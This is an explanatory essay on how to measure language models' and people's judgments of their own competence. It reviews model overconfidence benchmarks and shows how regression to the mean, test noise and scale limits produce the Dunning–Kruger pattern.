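# Measuring How Well Language Models Judge Their Own Competence, Without Regression Artifacts

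## Self-assessment, competence and the Dunning–Kruger effect

A self-assessment is an estimate of one's own success at a task. Researchers can ask a language model how likely it is to fix a particular bug, or how many of a hundred problems it will solve, then let it try and compare the estimate with the result. If the estimates were reliable, people who hand work to models could use them to decide which jobs need a human check. Psychologists have made the same comparison in people for decades. Their best-known result is the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something to overrate themselves at it. Researchers still dispute what the usual evidence for the effect shows, and the same dispute applies to models.

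If a model forecasts that it will solve 80% of a set of 100 coding tasks and then solves 55%, its forecast was 25 percentage points too high for that set. These two figures are not enough to determine whether the model knows what it can do. It might forecast 80% for any set of coding tasks, in which case it would look well informed on an easier set. It might have ranked the tasks almost perfectly by its chance of solving them but overestimated every chance. Or whoever assembled the set might have removed the tasks that models usually solve.

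*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave recent models 26 long engineering tasks, from GPU kernels to aircraft design. The models overestimated their scores on hidden test cases by 21 points on average. The benchmark excluded any task on which a frontier agent's average score reached two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the estimated ceiling, so a forecaster who knew roughly how well agents do on engineering work in general would overestimate scores on the remaining tasks. The evidence available to the agents probably also explains some of the 21 points. They scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the cases they could test against, so an agent that used its visible score as its forecast would overestimate by about that much.

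### Competence, observed score and self-assessment

Competence (T) is the success rate a model or person would show over unlimited tasks of a given kind. Nobody can observe it directly, but a test gives an observed score (X), the success rate on a finite number of tasks. The observed score equals competence plus measurement error. Self-assessment (S) is a stated or implied estimate of one's own success, on one task or on a whole set. For example, a decision to accept a bet that pays a dollar for success and costs a dollar for failure implies such an estimate. Overconfidence is the average self-assessment minus the average success, and a negative value is underconfidence.

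In the example, the forecast S is 80%, the score X is 55% and the competence T is unknown. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of their kind, the score has a standard error of about 5 points, so T plausibly lies between 45% and 65%. The forecast is too high for any value in that range. If the model had instead solved 11 of 20 tasks, the score would still be 55%, but T would plausibly lie between roughly 33% and 77%, a range that nearly reaches the forecast.

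### Before and after the attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish two moments for asking. In-advance confidence is an estimate of success before any attempt at the task. After-the-fact confidence is an estimate that an answer already given is correct. For ten tasks the two might look like this:

- In advance: 60% on each of the ten tasks, which amounts to six expected successes.
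- After the fact: 90% on six of the answers and 15% on the other four, which again amounts to six.

Estimates made before and after an attempt can both be right. The later estimate draws on information that did not exist earlier, such as whether the code ran, so it is unfair to compare one model's estimates from before an attempt with another's from after. The two kinds of estimate also have to be kept separate, because a reasoning model can work out the whole solution in its hidden reasoning before it gives a supposedly advance estimate. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero in their single-step experiments.

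More information does not always improve an estimate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on 100 difficult software tasks and had a second agent, built on the same model, estimate the chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, but its average estimate was 70% before any attempt and 73% when it could see the finished patch.

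### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the answers that get 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two models each solve five tasks out of ten:

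- Model A puts 50% on every task. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.5.
- Model B puts 90% on the five it solves and 80% on the five it fails. It is 35 points overconfident and its AUROC is 1.

Model B is more useful because anyone who knows how its forecasts usually compare with its results can treat 80% as a warning. No correction to Model A's forecasts can provide such a warning. A single forecast for a whole set, as in the opening case, is not enough to distinguish the two models.

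Real models show both faults to some degree. On 1,140 Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that every model was overconfident and most were better than chance at discrimination. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, AUROC for GPT-5.2-Codex was 0.62 before the attempt and 0.58 after it, but the error ranges are wide enough that the difference may be due to chance. When they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, the average overestimate fell from 39 points to 26, but the estimates were no better at separating good patches from bad (AUROC was 0.55), because confidence dropped about equally on both.

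Even good discrimination may not show that a model knows its own abilities, since it may only be identifying tasks that are hard for everyone. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that an outside model predicted another model's behavior better than that model did itself, when both were given the same record of its past behavior. Measures such as meta-d′ address a different problem, which is that a model's level of performance affects how good its confidence judgments look.

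### Three kinds of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" covers several errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sort them into three:

- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. A student believes she got five quiz questions right and got three.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than others. She guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
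- Overprecision is being too sure of what you believe. People who give ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, for the length of the Nile say, turn out to be right less than half the time.

In most research on overestimation, people answer one question at a time, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and say how sure they are. This method cannot measure overplacement because people don't compare themselves with anyone. It detects overestimation and overprecision but cannot separate them, because being too sure that an answer is right is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right. To separate them, researchers need people to estimate their total score and give a range around it. For example, a student who is far too certain that she failed an exam she passed shows both overprecision and underestimation.

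Most tests of language models also cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models several question sets and found average confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%. They point out that because they measured confidence item by item, they cannot tell which kind of overconfidence the nine-point gap reflects. The 80% forecast in the opening case covers a whole set of questions, so it does measure overestimation. To measure overprecision as well, the tester would have to ask for a range.

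The distinction matters because the errors can run in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their scores on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. They explain this without assuming vanity. Suppose someone expects to get five out of ten on a quiz but finishes it feeling that she got two. Since that feeling may be partly wrong, it is reasonable for her to guess three or four. If her true score is two, she has overestimated it despite reasoning soundly. She knows even less about other people's scores, so her guess about them stays even closer to five.

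### The 1999 experiments

The Dunning–Kruger effect takes its name from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which reported four studies of Cornell University undergraduates. In the first, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them by agreement with professional comedians. The second used 20 logic questions from a law school admissions guide, and the third used 20 grammar questions. The fourth used ten versions of the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards one must turn over to test a rule. Afterwards, the students estimated their percentile among their peers and, except in the humor study, the number of questions they had got right. The researchers then sorted them into quarters by test score. Each cell in the table below gives the actual average first and the students' average estimate second.

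| Test | Students | Bottom quarter, percentile | Bottom quarter, items right | Top quarter, percentile | Top quarter, items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 65 | 12 → 58 | not asked | estimate too low | not asked |
| Logic | 45 | 12 → 62 | 9.6 → 14.2 of 20 | 86 → 68 | 16.9 → 14.0 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 → 61 | 9.2 → 12.9 of 20 | 89 → 70 | 16.4 → 16.9 of 20 |
| Wason task | 140 | 13 → 53 | 0.3 → 5.5 of 10 | 90 → 79 | 10 → just under 9 of 10 |

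(The humor percentile is for ability in general, the others for the test.)

The famous graph plots actual and estimated percentiles for each quarter of the students, ranked by score. The actual percentiles climb steeply from left to right, while the estimates start above the middle and rise only a little, so the two lines are far apart on the left and cross before the right-hand edge. In the logic study, the estimates hardly tracked performance. The bottom quarter thought they had got 14.2 questions right on average, and the top quarter thought 14.0. The average estimate for all students was 13.3, close to the actual average of 12.9. In the grammar study, the top students' estimates of their raw scores were close, and they mainly underestimated their rank. Kruger and Dunning thought this was because they assumed everyone else had found the test easy too.

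For the bottom quarter, Kruger and Dunning proposed what later writers call the dual-burden account. The skills needed to do a task are also needed to recognize that one has done it badly, so the unskilled perform poorly and "their incompetence robs them of the ability to realize it". Grammar is the clearest case, because someone who cannot write a correct sentence will also have trouble recognizing one. Kruger and Dunning limited the claim to skills that consist mostly of knowledge, which excludes golf, since a bad golfer can see where the ball went. They also noted that people overrate themselves only when they know enough to think they have an answer. Most people, for example, realize that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs.

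Two further experiments provided evidence beyond the graph. Some weeks after the grammar test, students from the bottom and top quarters returned to grade five classmates' papers. Their grades correlated with the true scores at 0.37 for the bottom group and 0.66 for the top group. After seeing the papers, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students did not lower theirs. In the Wason study, a random half of the students received a short training packet in logic after the test. Trained students from the bottom quarter then correctly identified whether their earlier answers were right or wrong for 9.3 of 10 answers on average, compared with 3.5 for untrained students from that quarter. The trained students also lowered their estimates of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0.

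The training result is good evidence that knowing how to solve a problem helps people mark their own work. It is weaker evidence about why the lowest scorers in the graph overestimated themselves, because it does not measure how much of their overestimation came from lacking that knowledge.

### Regression to the mean

Cases picked for extreme values on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly related to it. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose thirty colleagues go bowling, and the five with the lowest scores play again. On average, those five will score higher in the second game, even without coaching, because their low scores usually came from both a lack of skill and bad luck, and the bad luck does not carry over.

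The second measure can also be the player's own estimate of how well they bowl. If people are selected for low scores, their estimates will tend to be less low than their scores, which looks like overconfidence. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that regression "virtually guarantees this result". They replied that regression alone should make the top quarter err as much as the bottom, whereas the bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off. But regression combined with a general tendency to rate oneself above average could also produce this difference, because that tendency would add to the error at the bottom and offset it at the top. Their Wason study is stronger evidence, because bad luck can hardly explain an average score of 0.3 out of 10. Later work has developed the objection much further, including *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky,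 2022) and the experiments in *Skill and self-knowledge*.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports the same graph for six language models answering multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Overconfidence was greater in weaker models and in rarer languages. The paper leaves open whether the cause is cognitive or purely statistical.

If twenty models all had a competence of exactly 60% and all forecast 60%, chance alone would spread their scores on a 20-task test from about 40% to 80%. The lowest-scoring quarter would look overconfident and the highest-scoring quarter underconfident, though every forecast was correct. Real models differ in competence and their forecasts are not exact, so poor self-knowledge may explain part of the pattern in a graph of forecasts grouped by score. Measuring that part requires estimating how much of the pattern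 would appear even if the models' self-knowledge were good.

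## How noise and scale limits produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern

A model with two equations is enough to work out how much of the Dunning–Kruger pattern would appear even among people, or language models, that judged themselves well:

X = T + e

S = a + bT + u

The first equation repeats the definition of an observed score as competence plus measurement error, e, which is mostly luck in which tasks came up. In the second, the self-assessment S depends on competence through b, the sensitivity slope. If b is 1, someone who is 10 points more competent than a colleague gives an estimate 10 points higher on average. If b is 0, estimates do not depend on competence. The constant a sets the general level of the estimates, and u covers everything else that raises or lowers an individual estimate, such as mood.

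The model assumes that e and u are unrelated to competence and to each other. This assumption can fail, for example when people notice during a test that several of their guesses were right. Their estimates will then partly reflect their luck, and the artifact will be smaller than the formulas below imply.

How much luck a score contains depends on the test's reliability, λ, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in competence. With λ = 0.7, people who score 10 points below average are on average only 7 points below average in competence, and bad luck accounts for the other 3. Their estimates follow their competence, so they are 7b points below the average estimate. For each extra point of score, then, the estimate rises by bλ points while the score rises by 1. The overestimate, S − X, changes by the difference:

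slope in a shared-score analysis = bλ − 1

(Equivalently, Cov(S − X, X) = b Var(T) − Var(X), and dividing by Var(X) gives the same result.) A shared-score analysis uses one test score both to rank people and to judge their estimates. If b = 1 and λ = 0.7, the slope of S − X on X is −0.3. Low scorers then appear to overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, even though estimates rise one-for-one with competence.

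A split design ranks people on one set of items and judges their estimates against a second set. The luck that put someone at the bottom of the first ranking does not carry over, so people who were 10 points below average on the first set are about 7 points below on the second. The slope becomes:

slope in a split design = bλ − λ = (b − 1)λ

This is zero when b = 1, whatever the reliability.

### A worked example

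Suppose scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the reliability is 0.7, and people overestimate themselves by 5 points on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the bottom quarter average 12.7 points below the mean and the top quarter 12.7 above it. The table compares a group with b = 1, in which the bias of 5 points is the same at every level of competence, with a group with b = 0.6. Each set of items has a reliability of 0.7 on its own. (Cutting one test in half would give two less reliable ones.)

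| | b = 1, bottom quarter | b = 1, top quarter | b = 0.6, bottom quarter | b = 0.6, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the set used for ranking | 47.3 | 72.7 | 47.3 | 72.7 |
| Average competence, and average score on a second set | 51.1 | 68.9 | 51.1 | 68.9 |
| Average self-assessment | 56.1 | 73.9 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| Overestimate, shared score | 8.8 | 1.2 | 12.4 | −2.4 |
| Overestimate, split design | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 |

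With b = 1, the shared-score analysis produces a graph much like the famous Dunning–Kruger one. The bottom quarter look badly overconfident and the top quarter nearly accurate, but the split design shows that both overestimate by the same 5 points. This general bias makes the graph lopsided, as McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) explain in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*. If everyone underestimated by 5 points instead, the bottom quarter would appear to underestimate by only 1.2 points and the top quarter by 8.8, so the most skilled would look like the worst judges of their own ability.

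With b = 0.6, part of the pattern remains after the correction. The slope is −0.58 with a shared score and −0.28 with a split design. The split-design slope still understates the shortfall in sensitivity, because the ranking test sorts people imperfectly, so the groups differ less in competence than in score. Dividing that slope by the test's reliability gives the true value, b − 1 = −0.40. Someone whose true competence is 10 points below average overestimates it by 9 points on average, 5 from the general bias and 4 from weak sensitivity.

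The shared-score result for b = 1 (8.8 and 1.2) is almost the same as the split-design result for b = 0.6 (8.6 and 1.4), so a reader who saw only the graph could not tell full sensitivity from a serious lack of it. Knowing that the analysis used a shared score would not help enough, because the slope in that analysis depends only on the product of b and λ. Full sensitivity on a test with a reliability of 0.42 gives the same line as b = 0.6 on a test with a reliability of 0.7.

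Sources of the pattern include luck in the score, self-assessments that respond weakly to competence, and the limits of the scale at 0 and 100. Of these, only luck is purely a measurement error.

### Luck in the score

A longer test would shrink the part of the pattern caused by test noise, and a perfectly reliable test would remove it. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, simulated people who knew their own skill and took tests of varying accuracy. The noisier the test, the more the low scorers appeared to overestimate themselves. They call a pattern that arises this way "fake".

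In one sense, low scorers still overestimate themselves, since the bottom quarter in the b = 1 example scored 47.3 and guessed 56.1. Andrew Gelman (2021), in *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, argues that even if regression accounts for the whole effect, it is worth knowing that people with low abilities overestimate how well they will do, because "it's still happening". A reader of his post objected that if measurement error is the cause, the test has underestimated these people's ability, rather than the people overestimating it.

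Gelman and his reader are both right, but about different quantities. The low scorers overestimated their score on that test by 8.8 points and their competence by 5. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* similarly notes that a score of 60% is an exact record of how a student did on a test, and contains error only when used as a measure of ability. For deciding how far to discount these people's next estimate, 5 is the better figure, because the bad luck that lowered their scores will not repeat.

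Some of the pattern in real data could come from luck in the score, and Greenberg and Cobeta say they cannot be confident how much of their own result is fake. They gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 people in the United States and asked each person how many out of 100 random people of their own age and gender they would beat. The bottom quarter put themselves at the 63rd percentile on average and the top quarter at the 70th. They estimate that their test correlates at 0.75 with general intelligence, which implies a reliability of about 0.56 (the square of 0.75).

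The slope formula is only approximate for percentiles, but it predicts that if people had full sensitivity, their estimates would rise by about 0.56 points for each point of actual percentile. They rose by 7 points over a range of about 75, or 0.09 per point. Luck alone could explain that only if the test measured almost no skill. The same is true of Kruger and Dunning's logic study, where estimates rose by 6 percentile points while actual standing rose by 74. Most of the flatness in these two data sets must have another cause.

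### Estimates that respond weakly to competence

A sensitivity slope below 1 can result from good reasoning, as in Moore and Healy's explanation of why people overestimate their scores on hard tasks. An estimate should start near the average and move away from it as evidence builds up. In Greenberg and Cobeta's example, someone new to darts should lower her guess only a little after three misses, but after a hundred terrible throws she should conclude that she is bad at the game.

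The ideal amount of caution depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose each person has a private impression of their own competence, equal to the truth plus some error. The best estimate gives that impression the weight

k = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(error))

and gives the rest of the weight to the average. The sensitivity slope b is then equal to k. In the worked example competence has a standard deviation of 8.4 points, so an impression with a typical error of 6.8 points should get a weight of 0.6. Leaving the general bias aside, people whose competence is 10 points below average will then overestimate it by 4, and nobody has reasoned badly. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths published a fuller rational model of self-assessment in 2021.

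Greenberg and Cobeta call this a real effect because it describes what people believe about themselves. They simulated estimates that leaned toward the average, then added 6 points to each to represent the common tendency to rate oneself above average. The simulated line nearly matched the line from their intelligence data. The match does not show that people judge themselves sensibly, because people who ignored plenty of evidence about their own ability would produce the same line.

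Random noise in the estimates does not flatten the line by itself. The term u appears in neither slope formula because overestimates and underestimates cancel out within each group. Greenberg and Cobeta checked this by simulating people whose estimates had twice as much noise as there was variation in skill, and the trend hardly changed.

Noise does flatten the line when the spread of the estimates cannot grow, as with ranks. McIntosh and Della Sala compare this to height and weight. Among 100 people, the 25 shortest will not all be among the 25 lightest, so as a group they rank higher for weight than for height. Similarly, the tallest rank lower for weight than for height. An imperfect relation between the two rankings is enough to explain this pattern, without a theory of why short people are relatively heavy.

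Dunning's answer to this kind of argument, which *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* quotes from a 2011 review, is that calling the pattern regression only relabels it and still leaves unexplained why people's estimates are so loosely tied to their performance. That is a fair reply where weak sensitivity is the cause, since weak sensitivity is a fact about people. But it does not support the dual-burden account, in which the unskilled have less insight than the skilled. In the two-equation model, everybody has the same b and the same amount of noise, and the low scorers still overestimate the most. (Krueger and Mueller made both the reliability argument and the regression argument in 2002, and Kruger and Dunning's reply dealt mainly with reliability.) The dual-burden account would need evidence that low scorers have lower sensitivity, or more scattered errors, than high scorers.

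### Limits at 0 and 100

Someone who got one question right out of ten can underestimate that score by at most one, but can overestimate it by up to nine. In Kruger and Dunning's study of the Wason task, the top quarter got all ten problems right, so they could only err by underestimating their scores. Even if b is 1, noise biases the average estimate at the ends of the scale, because errors there all go in one direction instead of cancelling as they would in the middle.

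This is a fault of measurement if the limit comes from the test, as when a test is so easy that good and excellent performers all get full marks. But no success rate can exceed 100%, however well it is measured. A model that succeeds on 97% of tasks can overestimate its success rate by at most 3 percentage points but can underestimate it by up to 97, so if its forecasts are imprecise, they will probably be too low on average.

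Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tried to separate the effect of the scale's ends from the effect of a shared score. They studied the hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. In the usual experiment, people choose between two answers and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. If a set is so hard that they get only half the answers right, their average confidence cannot be lower than their accuracy.

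In 17 data sets from Juslin and colleagues' laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each one-point rise in accuracy, a slope of −0.63. Correcting only for the ends of the scale reduced the slope to −0.41, and using only a split design reduced it to −0.42. Both corrections together reduced it to −0.20, with a margin of error that included zero. Juslin and colleagues warn that each correction rests on assumptions and that errors may build up when the corrections are combined. The −0.20 figure is therefore uncertain, but either correction alone removed about a third of the slope.

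Magnus and Peresetsky argue that the scale's limits alone explain the Dunning–Kruger effect. Their data come from 665 economics students in Moscow who took a statistics exam in two parts. After the first part, each student predicted their grade for the whole exam, out of 100, and earned a bonus point if the prediction was within three points. The average grade was 39.8 and the average prediction was 38.6. Magnus and Peresetsky shifted each year's predictions so that the two averages matched. This removes any overall over- or underconfidence and leaves only the slope of predictions against grades to explain.

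In their model, a student's predicted grade is the actual grade plus random noise. If the sum falls below 0 or above 100, the model replaces it with a random value within those limits. This assumes that b is 1 and that grades contain no error, so only the limits can bend the line. They report a near-perfect fit to the data and conclude that "there is an effect, but it does not reflect human nature".

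The fit depends on how they chose the size of the noise. They estimated it in two ways:

- Maximum likelihood picks the values that make the students' individual predictions most probable. It gives the noise a standard deviation of 12.7 points, in line with the actual spread of the differences between prediction and grade, which is 13.0. The resulting curve follows the data at low grades but not at high ones.
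- Least squares, as they use it, picks the values that bring the model's average curve as close as possible to a smoothed curve through the data. It gives a standard deviation of 29.6, and this is the version that fits almost perfectly.

The model matches the averages only with noise of 29.6 points, but that much noise would have made students miss their grades by roughly twice as much as they did.

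The noise level affects the model's predictions more at high grades than at low ones. By the model's formulas, a student with a grade of 80 would predict about 78 on average if the noise were 12.7 points and about 69 if it were 29.6. For a grade of 20, the averages would be about 21 and 24. Magnus and Peresetsky attribute the poor match at high grades to a shortage of students there, since only 14% scored above 60. That is a good reason not to read much into the upper end of the curve, but it does not make a noise level of 29.6 points believable.

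Limits at 0 and 100 can have little effect on predictions in a class whose average grade is 40 and whose typical error is 13, because the nearer limit is three standard deviations from the average student. Something else probably flattened these predictions. The students may have shifted their predictions toward a typical grade, which would make b less than 1. Luck in the grades may also have contributed, since students made their predictions with half the exam still to come. The model includes neither effect, so its fit cannot rule them out.

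### The same data can show overconfidence and underconfidence

Suppose a language model attempts 200 tasks. On half of them its true chance of success is 90%, and on the other half it is 70%. It can usually tell which kind of task it faces, but it mixes up one in five of each kind. It therefore states 90% for 80 of the easier tasks and 20 of the harder ones, and 70% for the rest. There are two natural ways to check it:

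- By stated confidence: the 100 tasks on which it stated 90% have an average success rate of 86%, so it looks overconfident.
- By true chance: on the 100 tasks where its chance was 90%, its average confidence was 86%, so it looks underconfident.

Both calculations are correct. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) used this to resolve an apparent contradiction between two lines of research. Psychologists studying how people revise their opinions had grouped judgments by objective probability and found them too cautious. Those studying calibration had grouped outcomes by stated probability and found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which random error distorts people's true judgments when they state them.

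The Dunning–Kruger graph groups people by score, which makes their estimates look too close to the middle. For evaluating predictions, Gelman instead recommends plotting the actual result against the predicted one. This suits anyone who has to act on a forecast, because they know the forecast before they know the result.

It also distinguishes sensible caution from noise. If people weigh their evidence ideally, those who estimate 55 will have an average competence of 55, even though b is below 1. If instead b is 1 and the estimates carry as much random error as the scores in the worked example, people whose estimates are 10 points above average will, on average, be only 7 points above average in competence.

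Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who call overconfidence a regression artifact seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. The 200 tasks show one way the two meanings can differ. Regrouping the answers could produce a 4-point error in either direction, but average confidence and average success across all the tasks were both 80%. Regression cannot create a gap between those overall averages, so it could not have produced the nine-point gap that Michael and colleagues found in eleven language models, although the choice of questions or the limits of the scale might have.

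### The argument from random numbers

According to a popular version of the critique, the Dunning–Kruger effect must be an illusion because random numbers reproduce it. An article in The Conversation describes a simulation of 1,154 fictional people, each with a random test score and a random self-assessed rank. On average, the bottom quarter outperform 12.5% of the group but place themselves at the 50th percentile, so they overestimate their rank by 37.5 percentile points.

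Ackerman, Beier and Bowen published a similar exercise in 2002, with 500 simulated people whose scores and self-reports correlated at 0.19. The bottom quarter scored 1.22 standard deviations below average but rated themselves only 0.21 below. The model at the start of this section predicts a self-rating close to that, 0.24 below.

Blair Fix (2022) gives the purest form of the argument in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*. The famous graph has one line for score (x) and one for self-assessment (y), and readers look at how the gap between them, y − x, changes along the horizontal axis, which is also x. Because x is in both quantities being compared, they will be correlated even if x and y are unrelated. Fix plotted a thousand pairs of unrelated random numbers the same way and got a bigger effect than Kruger and Dunning's. He concluded that the effect has nothing to do with human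 psychology.

This argument is partly right. Comparing the slope of y − x against x with zero is not a fair test, because luck in x pushes the slope below zero even when people know themselves well. Juslin and colleagues call this problem linear dependency and illustrate it with four cases that all have a true accuracy of 75% and a confidence of 75%. Errors of 5 points in measured accuracy produce a perfect negative correlation between measured accuracy and overconfidence. Fix's random numbers, in which nobody has any insight, also show that the pattern can arise without the unskilled having less insight than the skilled.

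But data in which nobody has any insight do contain a Dunning–Kruger effect. If self-assessments are unrelated to scores, then b is 0, people have no idea how good they are, and the worst performers really would overestimate themselves enormously. A reader of Fix's post pointed out that in a data set without the effect, people would know exactly how good they were. With a perfect test and perfect self-knowledge, y − x is zero for everyone and the slope disappears, although x is still on both sides of the comparison.

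Jonathan Jarry, writing for McGill University, stated the mistaken step as a general rule that random noise cannot rigorously replicate a real effect of human psychology. His example is a person who calls heads more often than a computer choosing at random would. The rule works there because the effect is a departure from randomness, but it fails when the effect is a lack of knowledge. If a student guessed every answer on an exam, random numbers would reproduce the results even though the student really did know nothing.

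Fix's requirement that the two correlated variables be measured independently also needs a qualification, because only the luck in the two measurements has to be independent. In a split design, the performer's competence still affects both sides of the comparison, as it should.

Fix relies on *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues, 2017) for evidence that the effect vanishes under a valid test. In the study, 1,154 students and professors took a 25-item test of science literacy and rated their ability to answer each item. Sorting them into quarters by score produced the familiar crossing lines. When the same people were grouped by academic rank, undergraduates in their first two years overestimated themselves by 2.1 points on average and professors underestimated themselves by 2.4.

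Luck on a particular test can't affect academic rank, so grouping people by rank works much like a split design. The remaining difference of 4.5 points is small, but how small depends on the gap in competence between the groups. If professors were 20 points more competent, for instance, b would be a little under 0.8. As Nuhfer and colleagues note, professors also had less room to overestimate because they scored near the top of the scale.

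These people seem to have judged themselves fairly well, whereas the estimates in Greenberg and Cobeta's intelligence study hardly tracked performance. The difference may be partly due to the questions, since it is easier to rate oneself on 25 specific items than to guess one's rank among strangers. Sorting people by score produced the same kind of graph in both studies, and random numbers sorted the same way produce it too.

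## What studies of people found after correcting for the artifact

Luck in test scores exaggerates the Dunning–Kruger pattern, so researchers had to correct for luck to find out how much of the pattern is real. Testing the dual-burden account is harder because it requires evidence that unskilled people have less insight than skilled people and that this difference inflates their estimates.

### Regression plus a general bias

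Krueger and Mueller, in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), argued that the pattern arises because self-estimates regress toward the average and people tend to think they are better than average. In their replication, the errors were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either factor. None of the variables they tested linked low skill to poor self-assessment. High scorers reasoned worse than low scorers in one respect, because they more often ignored their own estimates of how others had done when guessing their rank.

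Krueger and Mueller measured skill with one test and overestimation with another, so that luck on a single test would not affect both measures. *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* (Feld, Sauermann and De Grip, 2017) points out that these tests were unreliable. The correlation between test and retest was 0.56 for the easy test and only 0.17 for the hard one. The slope in a split design is (b − 1)λ, so with a reliability λ of 0.17, it would be just −0.17 even if people had no idea how good they were. A slope near zero on such a test is therefore weak evidence that people judge themselves well.

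In a reply in the same journal, Kruger and Dunning reanalyzed their original data with a correction for unreliable tests and concluded that regression did not adequately explain the results. The correction accounted for luck in the scores, but not for the regression that occurs when people's estimates are only loosely related to their scores and generally optimistic.

### Exams, debates and cash prizes

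The effect might also have depended on artificial tasks or on people's reluctance to admit failure. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which Dunning and Kruger co-wrote, tested the effect outside the laboratory. In the first study, 124 psychology students estimated their scores on a 40-point course exam as they handed it in. The bottom quarter estimated 30.4 and scored 22.2, while the top quarter estimated 32.9 and scored 34.8.

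Ehrlinger and colleagues took the reliability of this exam to be 0.50, the correlation between its scores and scores on a second exam five weeks later. They then divided the slope of estimates against scores by this reliability. In the two-equation model the observed slope is bλ, so dividing by λ gives b. By their numbers, the correction raises the slope from about 0.2 to about 0.4. They report that it barely matters for poor performers, whose overestimate drops from 8.4 points to 7.2.

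The 7.2 describes a student whose true competence is as low as the bottom quarter's average score. Most students in the bottom quarter were probably better than that. With an average score of 28.5 and a reliability of 0.50, their average competence would be about 25.4, so an estimate of 30.4 was 5 points too high. By the same calculation the top quarter overestimated their competence by about 1 point. The gap between the two groups' errors shrinks from about 10 points to about 4, a much larger correction than the published figures suggest. (It may be too large, since the two exams covered different material and some students may really have been better at one than the other.)

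Debaters gave similar results. At a tournament where nobody learned the outcome of the preliminary rounds until they were all over, 58 participants guessed after each round how they had done. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their matches but had actually won 22%, while the top quarter thought they had won 95% and had won 77%. Luck in the judges' scoring cannot explain much of the bottom quarter's overestimate of their scores. Correcting for the scores' reliability of 0.85 reduced it only from 2.0 points to 1.9, on a scale where nearly all scores fell between 22 and 27.

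Ehrlinger and colleagues then offered people money for assessing themselves accurately. At a gun club, 46 shooters took a ten-question test on firearm safety, and some of them could double their $5 payment if their average confidence came within 5 percentage points of their score. The offer made nobody's self-assessment more accurate, and there were signs that it made the poorest performers more overconfident. In a further study, 57 undergraduates took a 20-question logic test, and some could win $100 for guessing their score exactly, but none did.

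The results with these prizes are decent evidence that vanity is not the main cause, though the samples are too small to exclude a modest effect. They are not evidence for or against regression, because paying people who cannot tell how well they did will not make their estimates more accurate. The best performers also failed to win, so the results do not show that unskilled people have a special problem judging themselves.

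### A second measure of skill

Feld and colleagues found a way to remove luck that, unlike a split design, doesn't lose part of the real relationship. They asked economics students in Maastricht to predict their grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, on an exam four weeks away. Students who came within a quarter of a point were entered in a lottery. The 67 students in the analysis predicted 7.07 on average and got 6.45.

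Their second measure of skill was each student's first-year grade average, mostly from eight courses. They used it as an instrumental variable, a measure that is related to competence but not to luck on the exam. Writing X₂ for the grade average, the estimate is:

Cov(S − X, X₂) / Cov(X, X₂) = b − 1

Exam luck affects X but is unrelated to X₂, so it drops out of the numerator. Luck in the grade average also drops out, because it is unrelated to anything on the exam. This leaves (b − 1)Var(T) in the numerator and Var(T) in the denominator, so the method gives b − 1 itself and needs no correction for reliability.

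The ordinary shared-score slope was −0.77, and the corrected slope was −0.60. Sensitivity was therefore about 0.40: a student who was one grade point better than another predicted a grade only 0.4 points higher on average. According to the fitted line, a student at the 10th percentile of skill was overconfident by about 1.8 grade points and one at the 90th was underconfident by 0.2. (The paper prints 1.41 for the first figure, which does not follow from its own coefficients.)

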